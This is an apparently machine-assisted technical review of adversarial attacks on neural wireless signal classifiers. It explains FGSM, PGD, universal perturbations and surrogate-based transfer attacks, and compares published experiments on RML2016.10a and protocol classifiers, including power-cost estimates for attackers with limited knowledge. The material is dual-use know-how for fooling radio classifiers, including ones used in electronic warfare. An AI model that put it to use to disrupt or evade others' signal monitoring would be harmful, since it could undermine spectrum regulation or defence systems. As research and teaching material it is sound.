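# Black-box and transfer attacks on unknown wireless signal classifiers

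## What is an unknown signal classifier, and what does attacking it require?

A signal classifier is a model that assigns a received radio signal to a class, such as a modulation, a protocol, or "signal" versus "noise". Many recent signal classifiers are neural networks, and as with networks that label photographs, a small, deliberately computed change to the input can change their answer. In radio, this change is a perturbation, a weak interfering signal that an attacker adds to the signal being classified. An attacker with a full copy of the network can compute a perturbation directly, but usually has no such copy when the receiver belongs to someone else. The classifier is then unknown, meaning that the attacker cannot access its architecture or weights, and an attack under this condition is called a black-box attack.

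### From a window of samples to a label

Most of the experiments concern modulation, the rule by which a transmitter varies the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave to encode information. QPSK, for instance, switches the carrier among four phases, each representing two bits. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) describes recognising the modulation as a step towards identifying the communications scheme and the emitter. In civil use, modulation recognition helps radios find free spectrum and regulators monitor who occupies it. Militaries use it in electronic support, the part of electronic warfare that intercepts, identifies and locates emitters. There it helps to identify threat signals, according to *Deep Learning for Multi-Antenna Modulation Recognition of Radio Signals* (2026).

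A digital receiver shifts the signal down from its carrier frequency and samples it at regular intervals. Each sample is a pair of numbers, in-phase and quadrature (I/Q), which together give the signal's amplitude and phase at that instant. The classifier takes a short sequence of these pairs, called a window, and assigns it one label.

Engineers used to compute statistics of the window with hand-designed formulas and pass them to a simple decision rule. O'Shea and colleagues instead gave the raw samples to a convolutional network, as a grid of two rows (I and Q) and 128 columns. The first layer slides short filters along each row, the next combines I with Q using filters that span both rows, and a fully connected layer then weighs the results. The output layer produces one score per modulation, and the modulation with the highest score becomes the label. Their best network was as accurate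 on weak signals as the hand-designed features were on signals 2.5 to 5 decibels stronger. Above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 dB, the two approaches did equally well.

Researchers usually test attacks on RML2016.10a, a public dataset of simulated signals described in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016). It holds 220,000 windows, each containing 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 numbers. The windows cover 11 modulations, eight digital and three analogue, at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from -20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, with 1,000 windows for each combination. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that every symbol is equally likely, and the analogue signals carry speech from a podcast. The simulator adds clock and oscillator drift, fading, multipath echoes and noise, then scales every window to the same energy so that a classifier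 cannot use absolute signal strength.

Even without an attacker, classifiers make many mistakes on this dataset. Jafarigol, Alaghband and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, retrained nine published networks on it and found accuracies between 47% and 60% averaged over all noise levels. Every network stayed below 30% from -20 to -12 dB, and accuracy levelled off only above 6 dB. An attack therefore has little accuracy to reduce in the noisiest windows, and a drop means most where the signal is strong. VT-CNN2, a network that attack papers often target, may also be poorly suited to this dataset, because O'Shea and West optimised it for an earlier one and wrote that they had not tuned it for RML2016.10a at all. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues argue in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* that existing datasets of this kind have too few signal types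 and channel impairments to show how a model would perform in the real world, and they offer a replacement with 53 classes.

### The smallest change that alters the label

Write $x$ for the 256 numbers in a window, $r$ for the perturbation and $\hat{l}(x)$ for the classifier's label. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, define the ideal perturbation as the solution of

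$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{l}(x+r) \neq \hat{l}(x).$$

The squared length of $r$ is its energy over the window, so the shortest perturbation also has the least power. This version is non-targeted, since any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, for example by making the classifier label a QPSK signal as analogue AM.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic network, and attackers approximate. They use the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the quantity that training makes small: it depends on the network's weights $\theta$, the input $x$ and the true class $y$, and it is large when the network gives the true class a low score. For a small perturbation the loss is nearly linear:

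$$L(\theta, x+r, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + r^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The attacker can only influence the last term, which is the sum of the products $r_i g_i$. Suppose no entry of $r$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size. Each product is then largest when $r_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, so the best choice is

$$r = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

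This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If the limit applies to the total energy of $r$ instead of to each entry, the same reasoning gives the fast gradient method, $r = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$. Radio papers use both, though the energy limit is closer to a transmitter's power budget.

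The linear picture also explains why so little power can be enough. Take a purely linear model with 256 inputs whose weights all have size $m$. A perturbation that changes each input by $\varepsilon$ with the right signs shifts the output by $256\,\varepsilon m$. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{256}\,\varepsilon m$, or $16\,\varepsilon m$. Random noise would need 16 times the amplitude, or 256 times the power (24 dB more), to have the same typical effect. Real networks are only roughly linear, so the figure is an idealisation, but it shows why a shaped signal can do what ordinary jamming of equal power cannot.

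Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a series of small gradient steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the result back into the permitted range whenever it leaves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats PGD as the many-step form of FGSM.

Both methods use a fixed amount of power and do not try to minimize it. Sadeghi and Larsson came closer to the minimum power with a simple search. For each wrong class, they computed the gradient direction towards it and used repeated halving to find the smallest step that changed the label. They then kept the perturbation that needed the least power.

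### How strong is the perturbation?

Three power ratios describe the situation at the receiver. SNR compares the signal with the noise, PSR compares the perturbation with the signal, and PNR compares the perturbation with the noise. Multiplying PSR by SNR gives PNR, and since decibels are logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\mathrm{PNR}\,[\mathrm{dB}] = \mathrm{PSR}\,[\mathrm{dB}] + \mathrm{SNR}\,[\mathrm{dB}].$$

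At an SNR of 10 dB, the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at a PSR of -10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the power of the signal. The PNR is then -10 + 10 = 0 dB, so the perturbation is as strong as the noise. With the same PSR, an SNR of 18 dB gives a PNR of 8 dB, about six times the noise power, and an SNR of 0 dB gives a PNR of -10 dB, a tenth of the noise power. You therefore can't tell from the PSR alone whether the perturbation is stronger or weaker than the noise.

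Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" when its PNR is at most 0 dB. When they computed perturbations with full knowledge of VT-CNN2, a PNR of 0 dB was enough to make the network misclassify every window at each of the three SNRs they plotted. The term "imperceptible" is generous, because a PNR of 0 dB doubles the unwanted power in the window, a rise of 3 dB that a receiver tracking its own noise level might well detect. The ratios also don't measure the attacker's transmit power, which must increase with distance from the receiver.

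### Six things the attacker may or may not know

The gradient $g$ depends on the weights, on the current window and on its true class. A transmission over the air brings in more unknowns. In the simplest model the receiver gets

$$z = h_s x + h_a r + n,$$

where $x$ is now the transmitted signal, $h_s$ is the channel from the transmitter to the receiver, $h_a$ the channel from the attacker to the receiver, and $n$ the noise. An experiment that simply adds $r$ to a stored window sets $h_a$ to one. It also assumes that each sample of the perturbation lands on the sample for which the attacker computed it. Six kinds of knowledge are at stake, and an attacker can have any one of them without the others.

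- The target's architecture and weights. Without them the attacker cannot compute the target's gradient.
- The target's training data. The data fix which classes the target distinguishes and largely determine where the boundaries between them run. An attacker who lacks the data has to record signals of its own, and these arrive through a different channel from the one the target's signals passed through.
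- The current input. FGSM and PGD produce a perturbation for one particular window. An attacker who cannot predict the window needs a universal perturbation, a fixed one meant to work on many different inputs.
- The channels. The path to the receiver weakens the perturbation and rotates its phase. Half a turn reverses every sign, and a perturbation built to raise the loss then lowers it, at least to the first order.
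- The timing. At a million samples per second, the rate O'Shea and colleagues assume, one sample lasts a microsecond, in which a radio wave travels 300 metres. An error of that size in the path length moves the whole perturbation by one place.
- The target's output. The output tells the attacker whether a perturbation worked. It may consist of a score for every class or, with hard-label feedback, of the chosen class alone.

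What an attack requires also depends on who the attacker is. A separate jammer has to guess the current input and the timing, while a transmitter hiding its own modulation from an eavesdropper knows both exactly, because it generates the signal and can add the perturbation before sending. A result for one kind of attacker does not automatically hold for the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh et al., 2020) reviews work on both.

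"Black-box" means only that the attacker lacks the target's architecture and weights, the first item on the list. Papers that use the term differ widely on the other five. Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box attacker doesn't need the model, the current input or the timing, but their setup has no channel between the attacker and the receiver. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who learns from observed input-output pairs. In its experiments, however, the stand-in networks train on the clean training sets of the same public datasets that the defended classifier uses, and each perturbation is computed from the window it will disturb. That attacker has the training data and the current input, and so is in a much stronger position than "black-box" suggests.

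Papers in neighbouring fields also differ in what they assume the attacker has. For networks that recognise individual transmitters by their hardware flaws, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses "black-box" only for an attacker who has neither the model nor the dataset. In Wi-Fi sensing, where a network infers human activity from radio reflections, *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) assumes "no information" about the target model but gives the attacker labelled training data.

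Papers also use the intermediate terms inconsistently. From here on, a limited-knowledge attack is one by an attacker who knows part of the target's design or training but not its weights. The fingerprinting paper uses "grey-box" for such a case, in which the attacker knows the model but has to use other data. Adesina and colleagues give the different example of a gray-box attacker who has only an estimate or some statistics of the channel. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) calls its setting both "limited-knowledge" and "black-box", though its attacker has no access to the target's architecture or weights and cannot query the target.

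The term "white-box" is similarly imprecise. Adesina and colleagues require an over-the-air white-box attacker to know the channel to the receiver as well as the model, while *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) includes a white-box attack with limited channel information. Two success rates under the same label can therefore describe very different attackers, so a comparison has to start from the six items.

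### Transfer and queries

An attacker without the target's gradient has two ways to proceed. One is to collect labelled signals and use them to train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate with FGSM, PGD or a similar method, then transmits it in the hope that the target makes the same mistake. A perturbation computed on one model is said to transfer if it also fools another. The attacker does not need to see the target's output. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, states this condition as zero queries to the target while the attacker computes the perturbation. The first attacks on unknown modulation classifiers used this method.

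Transfer is a pattern observed in experiments, and it can be weak. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits using an ordinary network and one they had trained to resist perturbations. The ordinary network's error rate was 89.4% on perturbations computed on itself and 40.9% on those computed on the resistant network. A radio attacker can measure the error rate only on the surrogate, and that rate may greatly overstate the attack's success on the target.

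The other way is to learn from queries, inputs sent to the target to observe its response. If the target returns scores for every class, an attacker can change the input slightly and use the change in scores to estimate the missing gradient. With hard-label feedback, the attacker learns only whether the label changed, which makes the search slower. Queries can also supply the labels for training a surrogate, so an attacker may combine the two routes. Vassilev, in a presentation on attack taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists query access as a capability of the attacker, separate from the attacker's knowledge. This separation is useful for radio. Anyone can submit a picture to an online image service and get its answer, but Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker cannot query the classifier directly and has to infer its decisions from what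 the victim's radio does next.

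## How did the first attacks on unknown modulation classifiers work?

The first experiments appeared between 2018 and 2020. Sadeghi and Larsson began with an attack that needs no response from the target. Two other groups instead sent signals to the target and trained a surrogate on its outputs: Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha in *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), and Lin, Zhao and colleagues in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition* (INFOCOM 2020). All three groups worked in simulation, on RML2016.10a.

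### One perturbation for every window

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2 with a universal perturbation, which is the same for every window. To build it, they computed the most damaging direction for each of many example windows and then found the direction that these have most in common.

1. Train a surrogate. Theirs was a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. It has 256 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024, 1,024, 512 and 128 units, and 11 outputs, one per modulation. VT-CNN2 begins with short sliding filters, so the two networks process a window quite differently.
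2. Take $N$ example windows $x_1, \dots, x_N$ whose modulations $y_i$ are known. For each one, compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss and divide it by its length, so that every window counts equally:
$$n_i = \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\|_2}.$$
3. Stack the $n_i$ as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows and 256 columns.
4. Find the first principal direction of $X$, which is the unit vector $v_1$ that maximises
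$$\|Xv\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (n_i^{\top} v)^2.$$
5. Scale it to the power budget. If $p_{\max}$ is the greatest length the budget allows, the perturbation is $r = p_{\max} v_1$.
6. Shift $r$ in time by a random number of samples, moving whatever falls off one end of the window to the other end (a circular shift), and add the result to the windows that the target classifies.

The sum in step 4 consists of squares, so a gradient pointing along $v$ contributes as much as one pointing in the opposite direction. The vectors $v_1$ and $-v_1$ therefore fit equally well, and to first order each raises the loss on some windows and lowers it on others. Sadeghi and Larsson give no rule for choosing the sign.

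They first tested the method with full knowledge of the target, taking the gradients from VT-CNN2 itself. At a PSR of -10 dB, the universal perturbation cut the network's accuracy by about half. Gaussian noise of the same power, which they used to represent ordinary jamming, reduced accuracy much less, as did a universal perturbation from an older method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had developed for images. The older method is also slow because it computes a fresh perturbation for every example window in each of its rounds. With 50 example windows at an SNR of 10 dB, it took between 20.5 and 30.5 seconds, depending on the power allowed, while the principal-direction method took 0.3 seconds at every power level.

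For the black-box test, they computed the perturbation on the fully connected surrogate and shifted it randomly in time before adding it to the signal. The attacker therefore knew neither the target model nor the timing, but this seemed to weaken the attack very little. The perturbation was about as effective as the white-box universal one, and so more damaging than noise of equal power.

Sadeghi and Larsson report that a random shift does little harm to the attack but don't explain why, though the dataset offers a plausible reason. O'Shea and West cut their windows out of longer signals at random moments, so no position within a window is special. If the gradients share this property, the principal directions of $X$ are close to sinusoids, and delaying a sinusoid changes only its phase. The sign of $v_1$ would then not matter either, since a delay of half a period reverses it.

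A jammer could produce a circular shift in practice by transmitting the 128-sample pattern in a continuous loop. Any window of 128 samples then contains the whole pattern, usually starting partway through. A circular shift does not describe a single burst that overlaps only part of the window.

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

Usama and colleagues assumed an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can submit signals to the classifier and read the labels it returns. The attacker trains a fully connected surrogate on these signals and labels, uses it to compute perturbed signals, and submits those to the target. The targets were a convolutional network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the samples in order and carries information from one to the next. The researchers trained both targets themselves, then treated them as unknown. They trained the surrogate on only 10% of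 the test examples, which would be 11,000 queries if they split the dataset in half, as Sadeghi and Larsson did.

To compute the perturbations, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works instead of spending a fixed budget. In simplified form it solves

$$\min_{\eta} \; \|\eta\| + c \, g(x+\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the perturbation, $g$ is a penalty that stays high while the network still gives the right answer, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. For an attack that has to transfer, smallness has a drawback, because the search ends close to the surrogate's decision boundary and the target's boundary may lie further away.

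The perturbed signals nonetheless transferred, and Usama and colleagues report a 60% drop in performance for both targets. It is hard to say how strong this result is. The figure is more likely a relative drop, or one that holds only for strong signals, than a drop of 60 percentage points averaged over all noise levels. The nine networks that Jafarigol and colleagues retrained on this dataset averaged at most 60% before any attack. Usama and colleagues give no power ratio, so a reader cannot tell whether the perturbations were weaker or stronger than the noise. They also tested the targets only on signals that had already fooled the surrogate, which probably makes the success rate higher than it would be over all signals, the rate that matters to a jammer.

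Usama and colleagues' formula restricts every entry of the perturbed input to values between 0 and 1, a range that suits pixel brightness. I/Q samples are negative about half the time and would need rescaling first, but they do not describe this step. The group's follow-up paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019), extends the attacks to nine machine-learning classifiers.

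Lin and colleagues used the target's answers more systematically, following an algorithm that Papernot and colleagues had designed for attacks on other kinds of classifier. The attacker collects a small set of signals $S_0$, has the target label them and trains a surrogate $F$ on the result. It then adds new, synthetic signals in places where the surrogate's output changes quickly:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup \{\, x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_k \,\}.$$

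Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label the target gave to $x$, $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label with respect to the input, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The target labels the new signals, the attacker retrains the surrogate, and the cycle repeats. The surrogate is meant to copy the target's decision boundaries and need not be an accurate classifier. Each round can double the set, so five rounds could turn 100 signals into 3,200, all of which need labels from the target. Lin and colleagues do not give the size of their initial set or the number of rounds.

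Their target was a modified VT-CNN2, trained on 9,000 windows at each SNR and tested on the remaining 2,000. They compared FGSM and PGD with two related attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. All four attacks limit the change in each of the 256 numbers to $\varepsilon$.

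When the attacker had full knowledge of the target, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 was enough to cut accuracy by 50%, and the three iterative methods brought average accuracy about 10% lower than FGSM did. The black-box attack was weaker throughout. Accuracy fell more slowly as $\varepsilon$ grew, both at an SNR of 10 dB and at -8 dB, where the network made many mistakes even without an attack. The methods also ranked differently. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 and SNRs above 0 dB, one-step FGSM did about as much damage as MIM, and both did more than BIM and PGD. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the iterative methods' repeated use of the model, which in a black-box attack is not the target. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, all four methods performed about equally, and the researchers considered the perturbation too small for satisfying results.

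This is a problem for Lin and colleagues' claim of stealth. They plotted waveforms at 10 dB and judged by eye that a perturbation of 0.001 left the signal looking the same, while 0.002 produced small peaks and distortions. They recommended 0.001 for FGSM, but the black-box attack performed poorly at that level, and they conceded that attackers who want to stay invisible should try other black-box methods. Visual inspection is also a standard taken from photographs, whereas a receiver is more likely to detect extra power. Doubling $\varepsilon$ quadruples the power of an FGSM perturbation, an increase of 6 dB. Lin and colleagues do not convert $\varepsilon$ into a PSR, so their results are not directly comparable with Sadeghi and Larsson's.

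The two papers also seem to disagree about how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker doesn't know the target, though much of the disagreement may come from their different baselines. Lin and colleagues compared their black-box attack with white-box perturbations made for each individual window, which are the strongest available. Sadeghi and Larsson compared theirs with a white-box universal perturbation, which is much weaker. At an SNR of 10 dB, a universal perturbation with a PSR of -10 dB, as strong as the noise, only halved the accuracy, while their window-by-window attack never failed at that strength. Their black-box and white-box curves were nearly equal, which shows that a universal perturbation loses little when it comes from a surrogate. An attacker with full knowledge of both the model and the window would still do far better.

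### What did the attackers have?

All three attackers lack the target's architecture and weights, but they differ in what else they have.

| | Sadeghi and Larsson | Usama and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's training data | half of RML2016.10a | RML2016.10a | RML2016.10a, 9,000 windows per SNR |
| Surrogate's training data | not stated | 10% of the test examples | a small initial set, source not stated, plus synthetic signals |
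| Labels for the surrogate | not stated | from the target | from the target |
| Knowledge of the window under attack | none | complete | complete |
| Timing | random circular shift | exact | exact |
| Measure of strength | PSR | none | $\varepsilon$ |

In each study, a computer added the perturbation to a stored window and passed the sum to the target, without transmitting anything. Lin and colleagues describe Sadeghi and Larsson's work as a "direct access attack", which assumes the attacker has already penetrated the target, and they call their own experiments digital as well. Their description is a little harsh on the earlier paper, which describes an attacker who creates a perturbation at the receiver by transmitting a signal, but its simulation does leave out the channel between attacker and receiver. In his code repository, *Security and Robustness of Deep Learning in Wireless Communication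 Systems*, Sadeghi credits the concept of physical attacks to a follow-up paper on a different kind of system.

The attacks differ in how they use the true label. Sadeghi and Larsson need it only for the example windows in step 2, a requirement an attacker can easily meet by generating signals with a modulation it chooses. The attacker can then apply the perturbation to a window without knowing that window's label. Lin and colleagues' formula for FGSM uses the label of the window under attack, but they do not say whether the black-box attacker had the true label or used the surrogate's prediction. Usama and colleagues do not say either.

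Either way, the attackers in these two studies need the window itself before they can compute anything. This requirement suits a transmitter hiding its own modulation better than it suits a separate jammer. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), another early study that includes black-box attacks, considers such a transmitter and limits the perturbation so that the intended receiver can still decode the message.

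### How a shared benchmark can flatter transfer

Sadeghi and Larsson name only one dataset, RML2016.10a, so they presumably trained their surrogate on it, like their target. Usama and colleagues certainly trained both models on it. Sharing a dataset gives the attacker a lot of information that nobody lists as attacker knowledge. The surrogate has 256 inputs because the target's windows are 128 samples long, and it has 11 outputs because the target has 11 classes. Its training signals come from the same simulated transmitters, with the same symbol rate, and pass through the same simulated channel effects. A real attacker would have to guess all of this. Because all windows in the dataset have equal energy, a fixed perturbation also has about the same relative strength in all windows of a given SNR. Over the air, its relative strength would change with each transmitter's distance.

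Two networks trained on the same ambiguous data are also likely to have low confidence on the same windows. O'Shea and colleagues found such ambiguity in the dataset that preceded RML2016.10a. During pauses in the recorded speech, wideband FM and one of the AM classes both reduce to a bare carrier and are indistinguishable. Some runs of 8PSK symbols use, by chance, only phases that QPSK also has. Each window in that dataset holds between 8 and 16 symbols, so it can show at most 16 of 64QAM's 64 combinations of amplitude and phase. Such windows lie close to a decision boundary of any reasonable classifier, so a small perturbation may change the classifier's output even if the perturbation was designed for a different network.

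Lin and colleagues' results fit this account, though they used white-box FGSM. At SNRs of 2, 10 and 18 dB, the attack succeeded on at least 60% of the 16QAM, 64QAM and wideband FM windows that the network had classified correctly. For single-sideband AM, PAM4 and GFSK, the success rate never exceeded 40%. The attack tended to succeed more often on modulations that the network classified with less confidence. A black-box success rate averaged over all 11 classes therefore reflects both weaknesses of the dataset and how much the surrogate has captured about the target, and none of the three studies separates these effects.

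The worry would be stronger if the surrogate and the target had trained on the same stretches of signal. This could easily happen with the older dataset, where each window starts 64 samples after the previous one and so shares half its samples with each neighbour. If the windows were split randomly into two equal halves, three out of four windows in one half would have a neighbour in the other. DeepSig, which distributes both datasets, describes RML2016.10a as a cleaner replacement. O'Shea and West describe its windows as randomly chosen segments and do not mention a fixed overlap, so it may not have the same problem.

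Transfer does not require the surrogate and target to share training examples. Outside radio, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested surrogates trained on a separate set of data, in some cases using only a fifth of it, and perturbations from the simpler surrogates still transferred about as well. But separate examples can still come from the same source, and a radio attacker will find it hard to get data from the target's source. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* moved further from a shared benchmark by training its surrogate on separately collected recordings, though of the same LoRa transmitters that the target had to recognise. At equal PSR, universal perturbations computed without the target model succeeded less often than white-box ones. Sadeghi and Larsson found the two nearly equal, but their task and networks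 were also different, so the data may not be the reason for the gap.

Later work dropped two of the early assumptions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) put a fading channel between the attacker and the receiver. In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) trained the surrogate on signals received at the attacker's own location, which severely limited the attack. DeepSig now offers its early example datasets, including the one used in the first attacks, for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers make new ones from real signals.

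## Do perturbations carry over between different kinds of classifier?

A surrogate trained on the same benchmark as its target shares the target's classes, window length and simulated transmitters, but the two networks may still differ in their weights, layers or input format. How much these differences weaken an attack depends largely on how closely the networks' gradients align.

### The angle between two gradients

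For a given window, let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\hat{g}$ the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker has only $\hat{g}$, so it spends its whole budget $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$r = \varepsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}}{\|\hat{g}\|_2}.$$

To first order, the target's loss then rises by

$$r^{\top} g = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew $g$ would point the perturbation along it and raise the loss by $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$. The surrogate therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\varphi$ of the white-box effect. This derivation comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, whose experiments cover images and Android malware but not radio.

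To match the white-box attack, the attacker has to divide the amplitude by less than one, namely by $\cos\varphi$, which costs an extra

$$-20 \log_{10}(\cos\varphi) \ \text{dB}$$

of power. At a cosine of 0.5 the extra cost is 6 dB, so an attack that would succeed at a PSR of -20 dB with full knowledge needs -14 dB. At a cosine of 0.25 it is 12 dB, and the same attack needs -8 dB. A random direction in 256 dimensions has a root-mean-square cosine of 1/16, which gives 24 dB, the same idealised gap between shaped perturbations and noise as before. Even a mediocre surrogate is thus worth having: with a cosine of 0.25, the attacker still keeps a 12 dB advantage over noise.

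FGSM limits each entry of the perturbation instead of its total energy, so the formula changes slightly. The effect now depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each entry weighted by its size in $g$. If the signs agree on entries that make up three quarters of the total weight, the remaining quarter subtracts from the effect, leaving 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5 of the white-box effect.

The loss also rises faster when $\|g\|_2$ is large, so some targets are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. In the handwritten-digit experiments of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, simpler versions of each classifier had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Simple classifiers can also make better surrogates. The loss of a complex network can have peaks that depend on the particular examples it was trained on, and a perturbation that climbs such a peak may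 do nothing to a network trained on other examples.

All of this assumes that the loss is linear over the whole length of the perturbation. A strong perturbation can reach regions where the gradients point in different directions, and an iterative method, which recomputes the surrogate's gradient at each step, may follow a path that works only against the surrogate. In tests on image networks, *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that after the first few steps the surrogate's and target's gradients could diverge further with each iteration. This may explain why Lin and colleagues' iterative attacks no longer outperformed FGSM when the target was unknown.

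The decibel formula also applies only when the cosine is positive. On windows where the cosine is negative, more power makes the attack less effective, at least to first order. A higher loss also does not guarantee a wrong label, because the correct class may have scored well above the others.

### How much of the network must the attacker know?

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) ran the most systematic radio test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, reducing the attacker's knowledge in steps. Most of their target classifiers identify whether a window of 512 I/Q pairs comes from Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G. The signals are simulated at an SNR of 15 dB. One target is a recurrent network with three bidirectional LSTM layers, which read the samples forwards and backwards, and another is a convolutional network with two convolutional layers. Without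 an attack, they are about 91% and 97% accurate, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues compared a white-box attacker with five others:

- A1 knows the architecture but not the weights. The surrogate is the same network, trained from a different random seed.
- A2 knows the number, type and order of the layers but not their sizes. The surrogate has the sizes of its first two layers swapped.
- A3 knows only whether the target is recurrent or convolutional. The surrogate has one layer fewer.
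- A4 does not know the type of network. The attacker uses the convolutional network against the recurrent one, or the reverse.
- Atr lacks the target's training data and trains on signals that reached its own receiver.

A1 to A3 are limited-knowledge attacks. A4 is a black-box attack, but a generous one, since the attacker still has the target's training data.

Zhang and colleagues give exact accuracies for FGSM against the recurrent network at a PSR of -12.1 dB. They also report that white-box FGSM reduced accuracy to 62.0% at a PSR of -24.1 dB, 44.5% at -18.1 dB, 28.7% at -14.6 dB and 12.8% at -12.1 dB. The last column of the table uses straight-line interpolation between these points to estimate the effect of each gap in the attacker's knowledge. It shows roughly how much less power a white-box attacker would need for the same damage.

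| Attacker | Missing knowledge | Accuracy under attack | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | none | 12.8% | 0 dB |
| A1 | weights | 19.7% | 1 dB |
| A2 | layer sizes | 34.8% | 4 dB |
| A3 | number of layers | 35.6% | 4 dB |
| A4 | type of network | 48.4% | 7 dB |

In the linear picture, these power losses correspond to about 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 of the white-box effect. They are rough estimates for one network, but they are much smaller than the gap of about 30 dB between an ideal perturbation and noise for these longer windows of 1,024 numbers. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of network loses most of the perturbation's power, but the perturbation is still much more effective than noise. Random guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time. A2 and A3 reduced the classifier's accuracy to about that level, and the white-box attack and A1 reduced it well below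 that.

Zhang and colleagues present the other FGSM results only as curves. Against the recurrent network, the attacker with different training data did about as well as A2 and A3 until $\varepsilon$ passed 0.15, after which its attack improved more slowly. Different training data mattered less against the convolutional network, where the attack's results stayed close to A1's. Layer sizes and the number of layers mattered more for the convolutional network than for the recurrent one. The convolutional network was more accurate on clean signals but suffered more from white-box attacks once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.1.

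Zhang and colleagues then tested VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001. The attackers who lacked only the weights or the layer sizes did nearly as much damage as the white-box attack, with both FGSM and PGD. Attackers who didn't know the structure or the type of network did clearly less, though all four still did more damage than Gaussian noise of equal power. Zhang and colleagues report that an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 on this dataset corresponds to a PSR of about -10 dB. Halving $\varepsilon$ lowers the power by 6 dB, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 is about -16 dB. If Lin and colleagues left the samples unscaled, the same conversion applies to their FGSM results.

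Some details of the data probably help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues cut the protocol windows out of longer signals by moving forward one sample at a time, so neighbouring windows share 511 of their 512 samples. If they then split the windows at random, the test set contains near-copies of the training set, and every surrogate except the one for Atr has learned from those near-copies too. Each protocol also appears in only one configuration: Wi-Fi with BPSK, LTE with 64QAM and 5G with QPSK. A network could tell them apart by features that have little to do with the protocol, and different networks may well learn the same easy features. Zhang and colleagues say that successive windows in RML2016.10a overlap by half, which O'Shea and West's account of the dataset does not mention. If they are right, the concern about overlap also applies to the VT-CNN2 results.

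### Why the most economical perturbation transfers worst

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest decision boundary until the surrogate's label changes. It was the best method they tried when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. At a PSR of about -12.1 dB, it reduced the recurrent protocol classifier's accuracy to 8.1%, compared with 12.8% for FGSM.

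Without the target's weights, the ranking reversed and FGSM became the stronger attack. When only the random seed differed, accuracy was 38.4% under DeepFool and 19.7% under FGSM, although DeepFool used about 1 dB more power. When the number of layers differed, accuracy was 58.0% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FGSM, with DeepFool using almost 2 dB more power. The comparison for an unknown network type is not fair, because DeepFool used 8 dB less power than FGSM in that test.

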